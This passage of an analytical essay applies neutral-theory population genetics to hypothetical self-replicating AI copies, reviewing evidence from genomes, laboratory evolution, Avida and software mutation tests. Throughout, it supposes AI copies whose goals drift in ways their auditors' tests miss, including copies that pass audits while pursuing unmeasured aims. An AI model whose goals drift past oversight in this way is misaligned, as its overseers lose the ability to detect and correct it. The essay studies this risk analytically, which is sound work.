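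Changing the test from time to time wouldn't necessarily help. In *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size*, Johnson, Tobler and colleagues (2026) simulated fruit fly populations in which summer and winter favoured different genes. The alternation reduced Ne by about half across the genome, because each change of season gave a few flies an unusually large number of offspring. Designers who kept switching between mining tests and defence tests could reduce Ne among AI copies in the same way, and goals that neither test measured would then drift faster.

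## Evidence from comparing genomes

Living things have been copying DNA, with occasional errors, for billions of years, so biologists can test two predictions of the theory by comparing genomes. Neutral changes should accumulate at a steady average rate, and small populations should keep more slightly harmful changes than large ones. Both predictions hold approximately, but each has exceptions, and biologists still disagree about how many changes are neutral.

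### An irregular clock

The molecular clock found in early protein comparisons surprised biologists because, as Galtier points out, bodies don't evolve at a constant rate. If adaptation drove most changes in proteins too, one might expect long periods of little change and sudden bursts of it.

The clock turned out to be less regular than a simple neutral process should be. Biologists usually measure this with the index of dispersion. They count the changes in several lineages of the same age and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives an index of about 1. If four lineages have 4, 7, 12 and 17 changes, the mean is 10 and the variance is about 33, so the index is 3.3. Wilke notes that real proteins often have an index well above 1 and cites seven studies on the subject, the earliest by Ohta and Kimura themselves in 1971.

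Gillespie saw this as a point in favour of selection. According to Galtier, Gillespie repeatedly argued that several models in which selection drives most changes would also produce an only modestly irregular clock. A roughly steady clock is therefore weaker evidence for neutrality than it first seemed.

But neutral evolution can also produce an irregular clock because, as in Raval's networks, some versions of a protein tolerate more changes than others. A lineage that drifts into a fragile version gets stuck there, because almost any further change would ruin the protein. Once it reaches a more tolerant version, changes accumulate quickly again. Ugo Bastolla and colleagues had proposed this explanation after simulating single lineages, and Wilke tested it in whole populations.

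Each of Wilke's simulated genes had 75 DNA letters and coded for a protein of 25 amino acids. The protein folded on a five-by-five grid. If it folded stably into a chosen target shape, the gene's carrier could reproduce normally. Otherwise the carrier could not reproduce at all, so every change that survived was neutral. Wilke ran 500 simulations for each combination of population size and mutation rate.

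When the population size times the mutation rate per gene was small, changes to the chain were far more irregular than in a Poisson process. The irregularity faded as this product rose from about 10 to well over 100. In large populations, carriers of fragile versions lose more of their offspring to fatal errors, and this small disadvantage is enough to prevent them from becoming the ancestors of later generations. DNA changes that left the chain unaltered followed a Poisson process throughout.

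For fruit flies, Wilke puts the product at about 1, so this effect probably makes their clock less regular. It can't be the whole explanation, because some studies of flies and mammals also found too much variance in DNA changes that don't alter proteins. In the earlier example of a million AI copies with one neutral error per thousand copyings, the product is 1,000. If learned goals have fragile and tolerant versions in the same way, such a population should have a steadier clock than most animals, unless sweeps or upgrades make its changes arrive in bursts.

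### Measuring what selection misses

The second prediction is harder to test, because nobody can observe Ne or s over millions of years. Biologists infer Ne from genetic variation in living populations, or from traits such as body size that tend to go with it. They infer the strength of selection from the kinds of change that have survived. A match between the two supports the theory, but other processes can also produce one.

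The main method compares DNA changes that alter a protein with silent changes, which don't. Silent changes are possible because different three-letter DNA "words" can code for the same amino acid, and in many species they are close to neutral. πN is the average number of differences per site between two members of a species, counted at sites where a change would alter a protein. πS is the same average for silent sites. If protein-altering changes were as harmless as silent ones, the ratio πN/πS would be 1. A ratio of 0.1 suggests that selection keeps about nine in ten protein-altering changes from becoming common.

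πN/πS is therefore a rough estimate of f0, the fraction of errors that escape selection. The theory predicts a higher ratio in species with a smaller Ne. A related ratio, dN/dS, uses the changes that have accumulated between species.

### Bacteria inside insects

Some bacteria have lived inside insects for tens or hundreds of millions of years and can't reproduce anywhere else. Only a few may pass from one host to the next, so their populations go through repeated bottlenecks. They also rarely exchange DNA. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* (Wernegreen, 2011) compared bacteria from ants and aphids with relatives such as *E. coli*, which can reproduce without a host.

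Nearly all the species had been separate for so long that their silent sites were saturated, so Wernegreen compared two kinds of protein change instead. Conservative changes swap an amino acid for a similar one, while radical changes swap it for one that differs in size or polarity and are more likely to do harm. The ratio of radical to conservative changes was higher in the insect bacteria in 66 to 79 per cent of the genes that the species shared.

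There are at least three possible explanations. Drift may have overwhelmed selection in small populations. Because the bacteria don't recombine, harmful changes may also have spread through linkage to helpful ones, or accumulated through Muller's ratchet. Or life inside an insect may have made some proteins less important, so that changes to them did less harm. The last explanation should apply mainly to certain kinds of gene, but Wernegreen found the pattern in every category, including genes for basic processes that any cell needs. That favours drift and linkage, though the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A population of AI copies would be exposed to both drift and linkage if it founded each settlement with a few copies and the copies never exchanged details.

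### Population size across species

A much broader test gave a weaker result. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated Ne for 120 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms. They divided each species' genetic variety by its mutation rate, which other researchers had measured by sequencing parents and offspring or laboratory lines. For a species with two sets of genes, the formula is

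Ne = π / (4μ),

where π is the share of sites at which two copies of the DNA differ, and μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. If two copies differ at one site in 100 and the mutation rate is one in 100 million, Ne is 250,000.

The estimates varied by a factor of almost 10,000. The table also gives 1/(2Ne), the approximate size of disadvantage at which drift and selection are equally strong.

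| Species or group | Estimated Ne | Boundary between drift and selection |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a single-celled organism (the highest) | 88.3 million | 1 in 177 million |
| Fungi (median) | 8.5 million | 1 in 17 million |
| Birds (median) | 99,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
| Mammals (median) | 61,000 | 1 in 122,000 |
| Green monkey (the lowest) | 12,500 | 1 in 25,000 |

Selection should therefore have almost no effect on a disadvantage of one part in a million in a typical mammal, but should act on it effectively in a typical fungus. Yet when Lewin and Eyre-Walker compared all the species with data on both measures, they found no significant relation between Ne and πN/πS (p = 0.22). The expected relation appeared only when they controlled for whether each species reproduces sexually (p = 0.003). Even then, Ne and reproductive mode together explained only about a quarter of the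 variation in the ratio.

At a given Ne, asexual species had higher ratios than sexual ones. Lewin and Eyre-Walker suggest that selective sweeps are one reason, because in asexual species they remove variation from the whole genome. Harmful variants then return to their usual numbers sooner than neutral ones, because selection keeps them from ever becoming very common. For a while, they therefore make up an unusually large share of the variation. Selection may also be weaker in some asexual species. Duckweed, for example, has a simpler body and life cycle than most plants, which may have made some of its genes less important.

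Since AI copies with one parent each would be asexual in this sense, a large Ne might protect them less than formulas that treat each detail separately suggest. But the evidence for this is modest. The relation between Ne and πN/πS appeared only after researchers made an adjustment, though they had good theoretical reasons for it. Measurement error could also create part of the relation, because researchers who overestimate a species' silent variety will tend to get too high an Ne and too low a πN/πS.

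The mutation rates add further uncertainty. Estimates from the same two parents and their offspring can differ twofold depending on the software. In long-lived species, laboratory animals often breed younger than wild ones, which may make mutation rates look too low and Ne too high.

Shared ancestry can also create a false pattern. Across all the species, those with a small Ne had larger genomes. Biologists had predicted this on the theory that small populations fail to remove slightly harmful extra DNA. But related species tend to have similar Ne and genome size, so 48 mammals don't provide 48 independent tests. When Lewin and Eyre-Walker corrected for this, the share of variation in genome size explained by Ne fell from 53 per cent to 2 per cent.

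The study also found that, among 50 species with suitable data, a tenfold larger head count was associated with an Ne only 1.23 times as large. If that relation held over a wider range, a population a million times larger would have an Ne only about 3.5 times as large.

### The missing pattern in birds

Other comparisons have generally supported the prediction. Galtier describes extensive evidence from plants and animals that protein changes are relatively more common in species that probably have a small Ne. Stretches of DNA that control when genes are active also decay faster in primates than in rodents, which have larger populations. Birds were an exception. Large birds should have a smaller Ne than small ones and therefore a higher dN/dS, but several studies did not find this difference.

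Bolívar, Guéguen and colleagues (2019), in *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory*, traced the problem to a bias in how DNA passes from parents to offspring. The four DNA letters are A, T, G and C. When a bird inherits a G or C from one parent and an A or T from the other at the same position, the repair of DNA breaks can convert one version into the other, more often to the G or C. These letters then spread as if selection favoured them, even if they don't benefit the bird. The bias distorts dN/dS by different amounts in different species.

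Bolívar and colleagues analysed 7,986 genes from 47 bird species. When they included all changes, the correlation between body mass and dN/dS was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they used only changes that the bias can't affect, such as A to T or G to C, the correlation rose to 0.57. Lifespan and age at maturity also correlated positively with dN/dS, but only the correlation with body mass remained statistically significant after a correction for shared ancestry.

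The researchers assumed that the theory was unlikely to fail in birds and looked for something that might be hiding the pattern. Such a search can produce false positives. But biologists had already documented the bias in birds and knew how it should affect substitution rates, which makes the explanation more credible than an arbitrary choice of which changes to count.

AI copies could have a similar bias if they recombined. Suppose two copies merge their files, and the software keeps the longer version wherever the files differ. Longer descriptions of goals would then spread even if they had no effect on replication or auditing. Galtier notes that the effect of the bias in DNA depends on its size multiplied by Ne, as the effect of selection does. A slight bias in merging could therefore have little effect in a small population but determine the outcome in a large one.

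### Mutation rates and the drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that drift limits how accurate copying can become, and he developed the idea with Way Sung and other colleagues. If they are right, species with a larger Ne should have lower mutation rates. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary by three orders of magnitude across life and tend to fall as Ne rises.

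Much of this pattern comes from the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is less clear whether drift explains the differences among vertebrates, whose population sizes vary much less. Some cases outside the vertebrates also fit the pattern poorly. For example, *Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate but High Rate of Slippage Mutations* found that a slime mould mutates about as often as two other single-celled organisms, though they seem to differ from it in both Ne and genome size.

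Physical limits on accuracy don't seem to explain why mutation rates stop falling. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria that lacked one of their DNA repair systems quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so cells apparently have ways to become more accurate that they don't normally use. This fits the drift barrier, but *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* points out that accuracy also takes energy. Even in a population without drift, selection might stop improving accuracy when the benefit no longer justifies the energy used.

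Selection for accurate copying should be weaker in sexual species than among copies with one parent each. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that in a sexual species, a gene that causes extra mutations is soon separated from most of them. Its disadvantage is therefore only about as large as the harm from one generation's extra mutations.

The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* shows how hard it is to test the drift barrier. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, sequenced parents and offspring and found about 137 new mutations per genome in each sexual generation. This rate, roughly one mutation for every 300,000 DNA letters, was a hundred times higher than any previously reported for another cellular organism.

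Between 93 and 98 per cent of these mutations are associated with a defence against mobile DNA, which spreads by inserting copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. The fungus detects duplicated stretches of DNA and disables them by filling them with mutations. The defence mostly misses ordinary genes, but it still mutates some of them. Strains with a working defence had about five new mutations in their genes per generation, around 30 times as many as a strain in which the researchers had disabled it. Most of these mutations were outside the duplicated stretches.

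Policing in an AI population could have a similar side effect. A program that rewrote suspicious files might occasionally damage harmless ones. In the formula for neutral change, f0 × u, stricter policing would then reduce f0 but increase u, the rate of copying errors.

On a graph of mutation rate against Ne, *Neurospora* falls close to the line through other species. Wang and colleagues explain that this may not be strong support for the drift barrier, because they calculated Ne by dividing genetic variety by the mutation rate. If two species have equal variety and one mutates 100 times as often, its calculated Ne will be 100 times smaller, whatever its real population size. When Wang and colleagues plotted three very different estimates of the fungus's mutation rate, all three fell roughly where the theory predicted.

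To see how serious the problem was, they shuffled the figures for genetic variety among the species 10,000 times and recalculated Ne. In every shuffled set, mutation rates fell as Ne rose, and the relation was statistically significant in all but four. The slope in the real data was steeper than in about 97 per cent of the shuffled sets, so there is probably some real relation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears from the graph. A better test would need a measure of Ne that doesn't depend on the mutation rate.

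### How much evolution is neutral?

*Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* divides the neutral theory into three claims: nearly all new mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful, most fixed differences between species are neutral, and selection on one part of the genome has little effect on neutral variants elsewhere. Genome data have cast doubt on all three, and Ohta's work on slightly harmful changes contributed to the doubt about the first.

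Kern and Hahn argued in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018) that the evidence for the theory had been unreliable from the start and that modern data firmly refute its claim to apply universally. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Is the neutral theory dead?* (2018), they criticized Kimura's original argument about the limits of selection, which other biologists had challenged as soon as it appeared. In a 2019 reply, Jeffrey Jensen and six colleagues rejected Kern and Hahn's assessment and maintained that the founding ideas of Kimura and Ohta were correct.

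Some evidence for selection comes from comparing variation within a species with differences between species. Suppose a species has 20 protein-altering variants for every 80 silent ones. If the protein-altering variants are neutral, the fixed differences between it and a related species should have the same ratio. If there are instead 40 protein changes for every 80 silent ones, selection appears to have helped half of the protein changes spread. Galtier reports that estimates of this share range from almost zero to about 90 per cent, depending on the species, the genes and the method.

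The comparison can mislead if a population's size has changed. A species whose population used to be small may have fixed slightly harmful changes that selection would now keep rare, and the method would count them as helpful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, argue more generally that selection against harmful changes has confused the search for helpful ones. Galtier adds that some helpful changes may compensate for earlier damage rather than adapt the organism to anything new.

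Some biologists also cite hitchhiking as evidence against the neutral theory. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* argues that a neutral variant is still neutral if it spread alongside a helpful one.

The answer also depends on whether one counts changes in proteins or in all DNA. Lewin and Eyre-Walker cite estimates that selection acts on about 8 per cent of the human genome but perhaps 70 per cent of the fruit fly's. Most human DNA could therefore be changing neutrally even if many changes in human proteins are not neutral.

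### When the process is not neutral but the result looks neutral

The most recent challenge is *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* by Song, Chen, Shen and Zhang (2025). They used experiments in which researchers had made many versions of a gene in yeast or *E. coli* and measured how fast the cells carrying them grew. More than 1 per cent of the mutations that altered proteins were beneficial.

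Selection is so effective in large populations that even a small share of advantageous mutations would overwhelm neutral change. With an Ne of 10 million, which the researchers used for yeast, a mutation with a 0.5 per cent advantage becomes fixed about 100,000 times as often as a neutral one. If one mutation in a hundred had that advantage, protein changes would accumulate about a thousand times as fast as neutral changes, but in nature they usually accumulate more slowly than silent ones.

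The proposed solution is that conditions keep changing. A mutation that helps in one environment may do harm in the next, so it starts to spread and then declines before reaching fixation. Most of the changes that become fixed are neutral. Zhang says in *A new theory of molecular evolution* (2025), a press release, that "the outcome was neutral, but the process was not neutral".

The researchers tested this by letting yeast evolve for 800 generations. Some populations stayed in one growth medium, while others moved to a new medium every 80 generations. Fewer beneficial mutations became common in the changing conditions. In at least nine of the ten sets of changing conditions, the team saw signs that mutations which helped in one medium did harm in another.

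One of several objections in the published peer reviews was that the data on mutations left out essential genes, in which many changes are fatal, and so might exaggerate the share of mutations that are beneficial. The authors answered that fewer than 20 per cent of genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential. Even if no protein change in those genes could ever spread, the predicted rate would fall by less than a fifth.

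The same reviewer worried that many of the benefits were too small to distinguish from measurement error. The authors repeated the analysis with stricter statistical thresholds, and again with a tenfold lower rate of beneficial mutations, and reached the same conclusion. These answers are strong because the predicted excess is so large that most of it would remain even after a big error in the count.

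The objection that laboratory conditions are artificial is harder to dismiss. Nobody knows how often the same mutations would help in the wild. Under the paper's own theory, a mutation's benefit in one medium is a poor predictor of its effect elsewhere, so the 1 per cent figure may apply only to a population that has just entered an unfamiliar environment.

One reviewer of the yeast experiment pointed out that changing conditions could hinder adaptation whether or not the neutral theory was true. The authors replied that they had designed the experiment to test their own model and that the data on mutations had already refuted the neutral theory. Another reviewer quoted dN/dS values of about 0.8 to 1.8 in changing conditions and 1.5 to 2 in constant ones. The values were lower in changing conditions, as predicted, but still well above those of most natural proteins.

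The researchers had sequenced only one yeast cell line from each population, so some of the mutations they counted as fixed may not have spread to the whole population. They argued that this would make the difference between constant and changing conditions look smaller than it was. Reviewers also complained that the paper overstated its novelty, since biologists had studied fluctuating selection for decades. The researchers toned down their claims and discussed more of the earlier work.

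One reviewer, the evolutionary biologist Olivier Tenaillon, disputed the suggestion that the model might matter even more for multicellular organisms. A long-lived animal passes through many environments and has many tissues, so a mutation's overall effect is already an average, which makes the mutation less likely to be beneficial at any particular time. Tenaillon also stressed that timing matters, because beneficial mutations have time to take over when conditions change slowly but barely begin to spread when conditions change very quickly.

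The same would be true of AI copies. In the earlier example of a trillion copies, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage took about 2,300 generations to take over. If the copies' work changed every few hundred generations, a goal that helped with one task might never take over. But copies that did the same work for millions of generations would be more like the yeast in a constant medium, and a goal that helped with that work would have time to spread to all of them.

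## Evidence from laboratory populations and digital organisms

Unlike biologists who compare genomes, laboratory researchers can choose the population size, count the generations and freeze the ancestor for comparison. Their results support a steady neutral clock and show that even slightly larger populations lose much less fitness to harmful mutations. But the experiments are short. The longest described here with living organisms covers 40,000 generations of bacteria, and those with animals last a few hundred generations at most.

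### Silent changes in bacteria

Richard Lenski's group has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* growing separately for more than 40,000 generations. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, sequenced 19 bacteria from eight of these populations, excluding populations whose mutation rates had risen sharply early on. In all but one of the bacteria, protein-altering mutations were more common, relative to silent ones, than neutral evolution would produce. Selection had evidently favoured many of the protein-altering mutations, so the team used only silent ones to measure the mutation rate.

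The 19 genomes contained 52 silent changes, but these came from only 35 separate mutations, because some bacteria from the same population had inherited the same change from a shared ancestor. The researchers used these mutations to estimate a rate of 8.9 errors per 100 billion DNA letters copied (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 14). At that rate, an *E. coli* genome gains an error about once every 2,400 generations.

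The estimate holds even under strong selection, because selection on other genes affects which lineages survive but not how often a silent mutation occurs each time the genome is copied.

The study assumes the neutral clock to measure the error rate, so it can't also strictly test the clock. Earlier estimates by two other methods differed more than tenfold, and the new figure lies between them, so only a large failure of the theory would have been obvious.

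The list of mutations allows a rough check of how regular the clock was. The first bacteria listed from each of the seven populations that the team sampled at generation 40,000 had 6, 2, 2, 5, 1, 3 and 5 silent changes. The mean is 3.4 and the variance is 3.6, so the index of dispersion is about 1.1, close to the 1 expected for a Poisson process. With so few changes, though, the true index could easily be 3 or more.

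The errors were also strongly biased, with changes from a C–G pair to a T–A pair 14.5 times as likely as the reverse. If these were the only two kinds of error and nothing opposed them, the formula a/(a + b) implies that about 94 per cent of sites would eventually be T–A pairs. Many bacteria have far more C–G pairs than the remaining 6 per cent, so Wielgoss and colleagues conclude that selection or biased repair must be counteracting the errors. If copying errors in a neutral detail of an AI's goal were similarly biased, there might be nothing to counteract them.

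### A clock driven by improvements

A better test compares the clock with an independently estimated error rate. Kishimoto, Ying and colleagues made this comparison in *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* (2015), using *E. coli* that had evolved to grow at 44.8 °C. At generation 7,580 they divided the population into two lines, then raised the temperature by 0.2 °C whenever the bacteria were growing well. One line reached 46 °C after about 800 more generations and the other after about 1,250.

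The researchers traced 128 mutations that appeared after generation 5,212 and found that they spread in 22 clusters. They examined individual bacteria for three of these clusters, and each bacterium had either all of a cluster's mutations or none. A helpful mutation took over about once every 221 generations on average, along with any other mutations its carrier already had, including an average of 1.6 silent ones.

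Silent changes accumulated steadily at about 0.7 per 100 million letters per generation, even as the bacteria adapted. As the theory predicts, this roughly matches the team's earlier estimate of the error rate, about 1 per 100 million. More frequent takeovers would not change the rate, because each successful bacterium would have had less time to collect neutral changes.

The experiment by Kishimoto and colleagues confirms the rate of neutral change but doesn't show that drift caused it, because the neutral changes spread by hitchhiking with helpful mutations. A neutral variant spreading by drift needs roughly as many generations to take over as there are bacteria in the population, and in one this large, a helpful mutation would almost certainly have interrupted it. The researchers estimate that drift could complete such a takeover without interruption only in populations of about 10,000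 or fewer.

Dividing the population also came close to repeating its evolution with different chance events. At the time of the split, two types of bacteria that differed by 34 mutations made up 70 and 28 per cent of the population. The more common type won in one line and the rarer type in the other, although both lines had the same ancestors and the same rules for raising the temperature. Which neutral changes survived depended largely on which type happened to acquire the next useful mutations.

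One early hitchhiker was a defect in a DNA-repair gene. The defect slowed growth when researchers introduced it alone, but other mutations in the same bacterium compensated for it, and a further helpful mutation carried the whole set to fixation. By then the error rate had risen about a hundredfold. A fault in an AI population's copy-checking could spread in the same way if it first appeared in a copy with a much better mining routine.

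### Worms in groups of one, ten and a hundred

To test the effect of population size, another team kept 35 lines of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for 409 generations, with 1, 10 or 100 worms founding each new generation. Worms have two sets of genes, so the boundary between drift and selection is about 1/(4Ne). *Evolution of a Higher Intracellular Oxidizing Environment in Caenorhabditis elegans* uses the same formula for similar single-worm lines.

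| Worms per generation | Lines | Ne | Boundary between drift and selection | Change in number of offspring | Change in survival to adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | About 1 | 25% | −44% | −12% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5% | No significant decline | No significant decline |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 0.5% | No significant decline | No significant decline |

In the single-worm lines, the average harmful mutation reduced the number of offspring by an estimated 16.4 per cent, so about three such mutations would account for the whole decline. That disadvantage is below the boundary for a population of one worm but well above it for a population of ten. According to the fixation formula, mutations with this effect should accumulate at about 71 per cent of the neutral rate when Ne is 1, at 13 per cent when Ne is 5, and practically never when Ne is 50.

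These predictions fit the results quite well, although the formula is only approximate for such tiny populations. If every harmful mutation had the average effect, the groups of ten should have lost about a tenth of their offspring. The experiment showed no significant loss, but a loss of that size could be hard to detect with only ten lines. The mutations must also have varied in effect, and selection would have removed the worst most effectively.

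A mutation can be neutral in one environment and harmful in another, so the larger groups might still have accumulated damage that didn't matter in comfortable conditions. To check, the researchers tested the worms on very salty plates. The single-worm lines did even worse there, with the estimated average harm per mutation rising to 22 per cent for offspring and from 11.8 to 14 per cent for survival. The groups of ten and a hundred were still indistinguishable from the ancestor.

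Salt is only one kind of stress, and it may not reveal every hidden defect. *Abiotic stress does not magnify the deleterious effects of spontaneous mutations* (2015) tested other worm lines under heat, salt and oxidative stress, and calls the evidence mixed on whether stress makes harmful mutations worse.

Neither test could rule out small losses. A total loss of 5 per cent over 409 generations would be difficult to detect in ten lines, let alone five. About fifty mutations that each reduced the number of offspring by 0.1 per cent could cause such a loss. Disadvantages of one part in a million, like the one that auditors imposed on cube-builders, are far too small to detect in such an experiment. Even if one such mutation reached fixation in every generation, the total loss after 409 generations would be only about 0.04 per cent.

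Some evidence suggests that mild mutations are common. In *Mutation accumulation in populations of varying size*, Estes, Phillips and colleagues (2004) used worms without a working copy of a DNA-repair gene, which raised the supply of mutations a hundredfold. All but the smallest populations stayed relatively fit, but the larger ones declined more than expected from the researchers' estimates of mutation rates and effects. The researchers suggest that many mutations with small effects could explain the difference. DNA sequencing also revealed far more mutations than the fitness tests did, so many mutations had no measurable effect in the laboratory.

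The worm experiments therefore support the threshold for disadvantages of several per cent or more. The disadvantages that matter in a large AI population would be thousands or millions of times smaller, and the evidence for the threshold at that scale comes mainly from theory and genome comparisons.

### Mice and a frozen control

Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, ran the first replicated experiment of this kind with a vertebrate. They bred 55 lines of mice for 21 generations over about seven years. In each generation they mated brothers with sisters, chosen at random from a random litter where possible, to minimize selection. They also froze embryos near the start, then thawed them when the lines reached generation 16 and raised mice from them as a control.

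The experimental mice had litters 3.6 per cent smaller than the control mice's in the same period, a difference of about 0.22 per cent per generation. Their litters still became 13.5 per cent larger over the course of the experiment, apparently because conditions improved enough to hide the effect of the mutations. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the confidence interval includes zero and extends to a loss of 11 per cent.

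The control also prevented an overestimate of the effect of mutations. The mice's tails became 5 per cent shorter during the experiment, but they were only 1.1 per cent shorter than the control mice's tails. That difference was statistically significant, so mutations probably shortened the tails, but most of the change came from the environment.

All the lines had similarly small populations, so the experiment doesn't test how population size affects the decline, but it does show why it is useful to store the original. If AI copies replicated faster every year because energy was getting cheaper, their operators might wrongly assume that no harmful changes were accumulating. Running the stored original under the same conditions would reveal the damage, although comparing only replication would not detect a cube-builder.

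### Small populations that resist drift

With digital organisms, researchers can run many more generations and measure the effect of every possible mutation. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each program was 50 instructions long. About one in ten copies had a new error, and each copy replaced a randomly chosen program. A program could gain an advantage only by copying itself faster.

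LaBar and Adami evolved 100 small populations of 100 programs each and 100 large populations of 10,000 each for 100,000 generations. The small populations reached a median of 1.85 times the ancestor's fitness, compared with 2.05 times for the large ones. They then used the most common program from each population to start new populations of only 50, where drift was very strong. After 1,000 generations, programs from large populations had typically lost 6 per cent of their fitness, while programs from small populations had lost 1 per cent.

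To find out why, they tested all 1,250 possible single changes to each program. The table gives the median share of changes that had each effect.

| Effect of a single change | Programs from small populations | Programs from large populations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Slightly harmful (below 5%) | 11% | 31% |
| More harmful, but not fatal | 8% | 5% |
| Fatal | 33% | 37% |

The drift barrier keeps a small population from maintaining a design that depends on many small improvements, but it can maintain one in which most mutations either do nothing or do so much damage that selection removes them. LaBar and Adami checked this by repeating the experiment with small populations while blocking every harmful mutation. In the resulting programs, more of the possible mutations were slightly harmful, and the programs lost 5 per cent of their fitness under strong drift.

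LaBar and Adami also analysed a simple model with two possible designs. A fragile design is slightly better but requires n small improvements, while a robust design requires one large improvement. The robust design is the more likely outcome in populations smaller than

1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε),

where ε is the fitness that the robust design gives up and κ is the chance that a mutation is beneficial divided by the average size of the benefit. If n is 5, κ is 0.01 and ε is 1 per cent, this critical size is about 920. If ε is only 0.1 per cent, it is about 9,200.

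An AI population that passed through repeated bottlenecks might therefore evolve to lose less of its ability to replicate than the fixation formula alone suggests. This would not protect its neutral details. In Avida, more of the possible errors were harmless in the robust programs. At one error per ten copies, the shares in the table imply a neutral substitution about every 25 generations for programs from small populations and every 38 for programs from large ones, if the shares stay constant. So a population could become better at preserving its mining routines while its final goals changed faster.

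This result depends on which designs are possible. Avida can reward programs for performing logical calculations, but LaBar and Adami turned those rewards off because programs that evolve under them have few mutations that are only slightly harmful to avoid. They also note that small populations can evolve this kind of robustness only if both robust and fragile designs exist and evolution can reach either.

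### Copying that magnifies its own errors

The experimenters chose Avida's error rate, but errors can also arise without anyone programming them. Sinapayen's *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* describes grids of cells in which a small neural network updates each cell according to the state of its neighbours. Sinapayen trained one network to turn a square "egg" into a picture of a fish and then produce another egg beside the fish. Half the starting patterns in training were the network's own imperfect outputs, so it learned to copy anything close enough to the original.

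Each fish differed slightly from its parent and passed the differences on through its eggs. In one lineage, the fish had gone from three stripes to two by generation 98, then had three again in generation 99 and four in generation 100. With a network trained on both fish and lizards, a lineage sometimes switched from one to the other. There was no selection, because Sinapayen always continued with the first egg.

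The experiment measured how copying errors build up in a single lineage. Sinapayen calls this genetic drift, but each generation had only one offspring, so there was no population in which a variant could become more or less common. The average squared difference between ancestors and descendants grew roughly exponentially with the number of generations between them, and in one run this continued until they were about 82 generations apart. Independent errors of constant size would have produced only linear growth. The copying process therefore seems to have magnified existing differences, although the end of the curve is based on very few ancestor-descendant pairs.

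Some of the networks followed deterministic rules, yet their patterns changed. Sinapayen suggests that rounding errors or chaotic behaviour may be the cause. When one of these networks started again from the same pattern, it usually reached a similar result, so an AI that copied itself this way could acquire new goals with little influence from chance.

Such changes are not inevitable. Sinapayen mentions that it "proved trivial" to stop later generations from inheriting them. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), programs made exact copies of themselves and could not evolve until the experimenters added mutations. After 500 programs had then competed, the average copying time was 41 seconds, 23 per cent of its earlier value. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) also adds mutations deliberately, to a simple agent with 44 adjustable numbers.

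Digital experiments can therefore show how errors spread once they occur, but not how often they would occur in an AI population designed to copy itself accurately. The error rate depends on how the AI copies itself. An AI that duplicated its files exactly would be like the neural programs before anyone added mutations. An AI that trained each successor to imitate it would be more like the fish, and its goals might change faster with each generation rather than at the steady rate neutral theory predicts.

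## Evidence from software and language models

Software and language models resemble AI copies more closely than bacteria or worms do, so they can help show how many changes in a copy's goals behavioural tests would miss, and whether the missed changes would build up from one generation to the next. In these systems, tests miss a large share of changes. Some of the missed changes build up, but in language models they mostly move in a consistent direction, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

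### Changes that pass every test

In the formula f0 × u, f0 is the fraction of errors that escape selection. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured something very similar for 22 computer programs, from sorting routines to web servers. They deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random, then ran each program's tests. They edited only code that the tests ran, because a change to any other code would pass automatically. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited programs still passed every test, which is within the range of harmless changes in the Avida programs.

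Poor tests explain only part of this. About 27 per cent of edits to four sorting programs still passed tests that ran every instruction. When the researchers required only that one of these programs run without crashing, 85 per cent of edits passed. Thorough testing therefore cut f0 by about two thirds, but left it far from zero. If an AI's auditors let through the same share of copying errors as the thorough tests did, and one copying in a thousand introduced an error, a neutral change would replace the original about once every 3,700 generations.

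The researchers also examined 35 of the passing edits by hand. All 35 programs still sorted numbers correctly, but at least 29 differed from the original in how they ran or what they printed, including 12 that changed only the spacing of the output. Such differences hardly matter in a sorting program, but they could matter a great deal in a goal if the tests left out the part that somebody cared about.

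Edits that pass a program's tests can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, Schulte and colleagues made one random edit after another and kept only the versions that passed every test. After 250 edits, the programs had become more tolerant of further edits, much as populations on Raval's neutral networks do.

Some differences between variants showed up only in new conditions. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that passed the existing tests. They then ran a test that exposed the bug. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed because a random edit had happened to remove the bug. Those edits helped, but others that pass the old tests could just as well do damage in a new situation.

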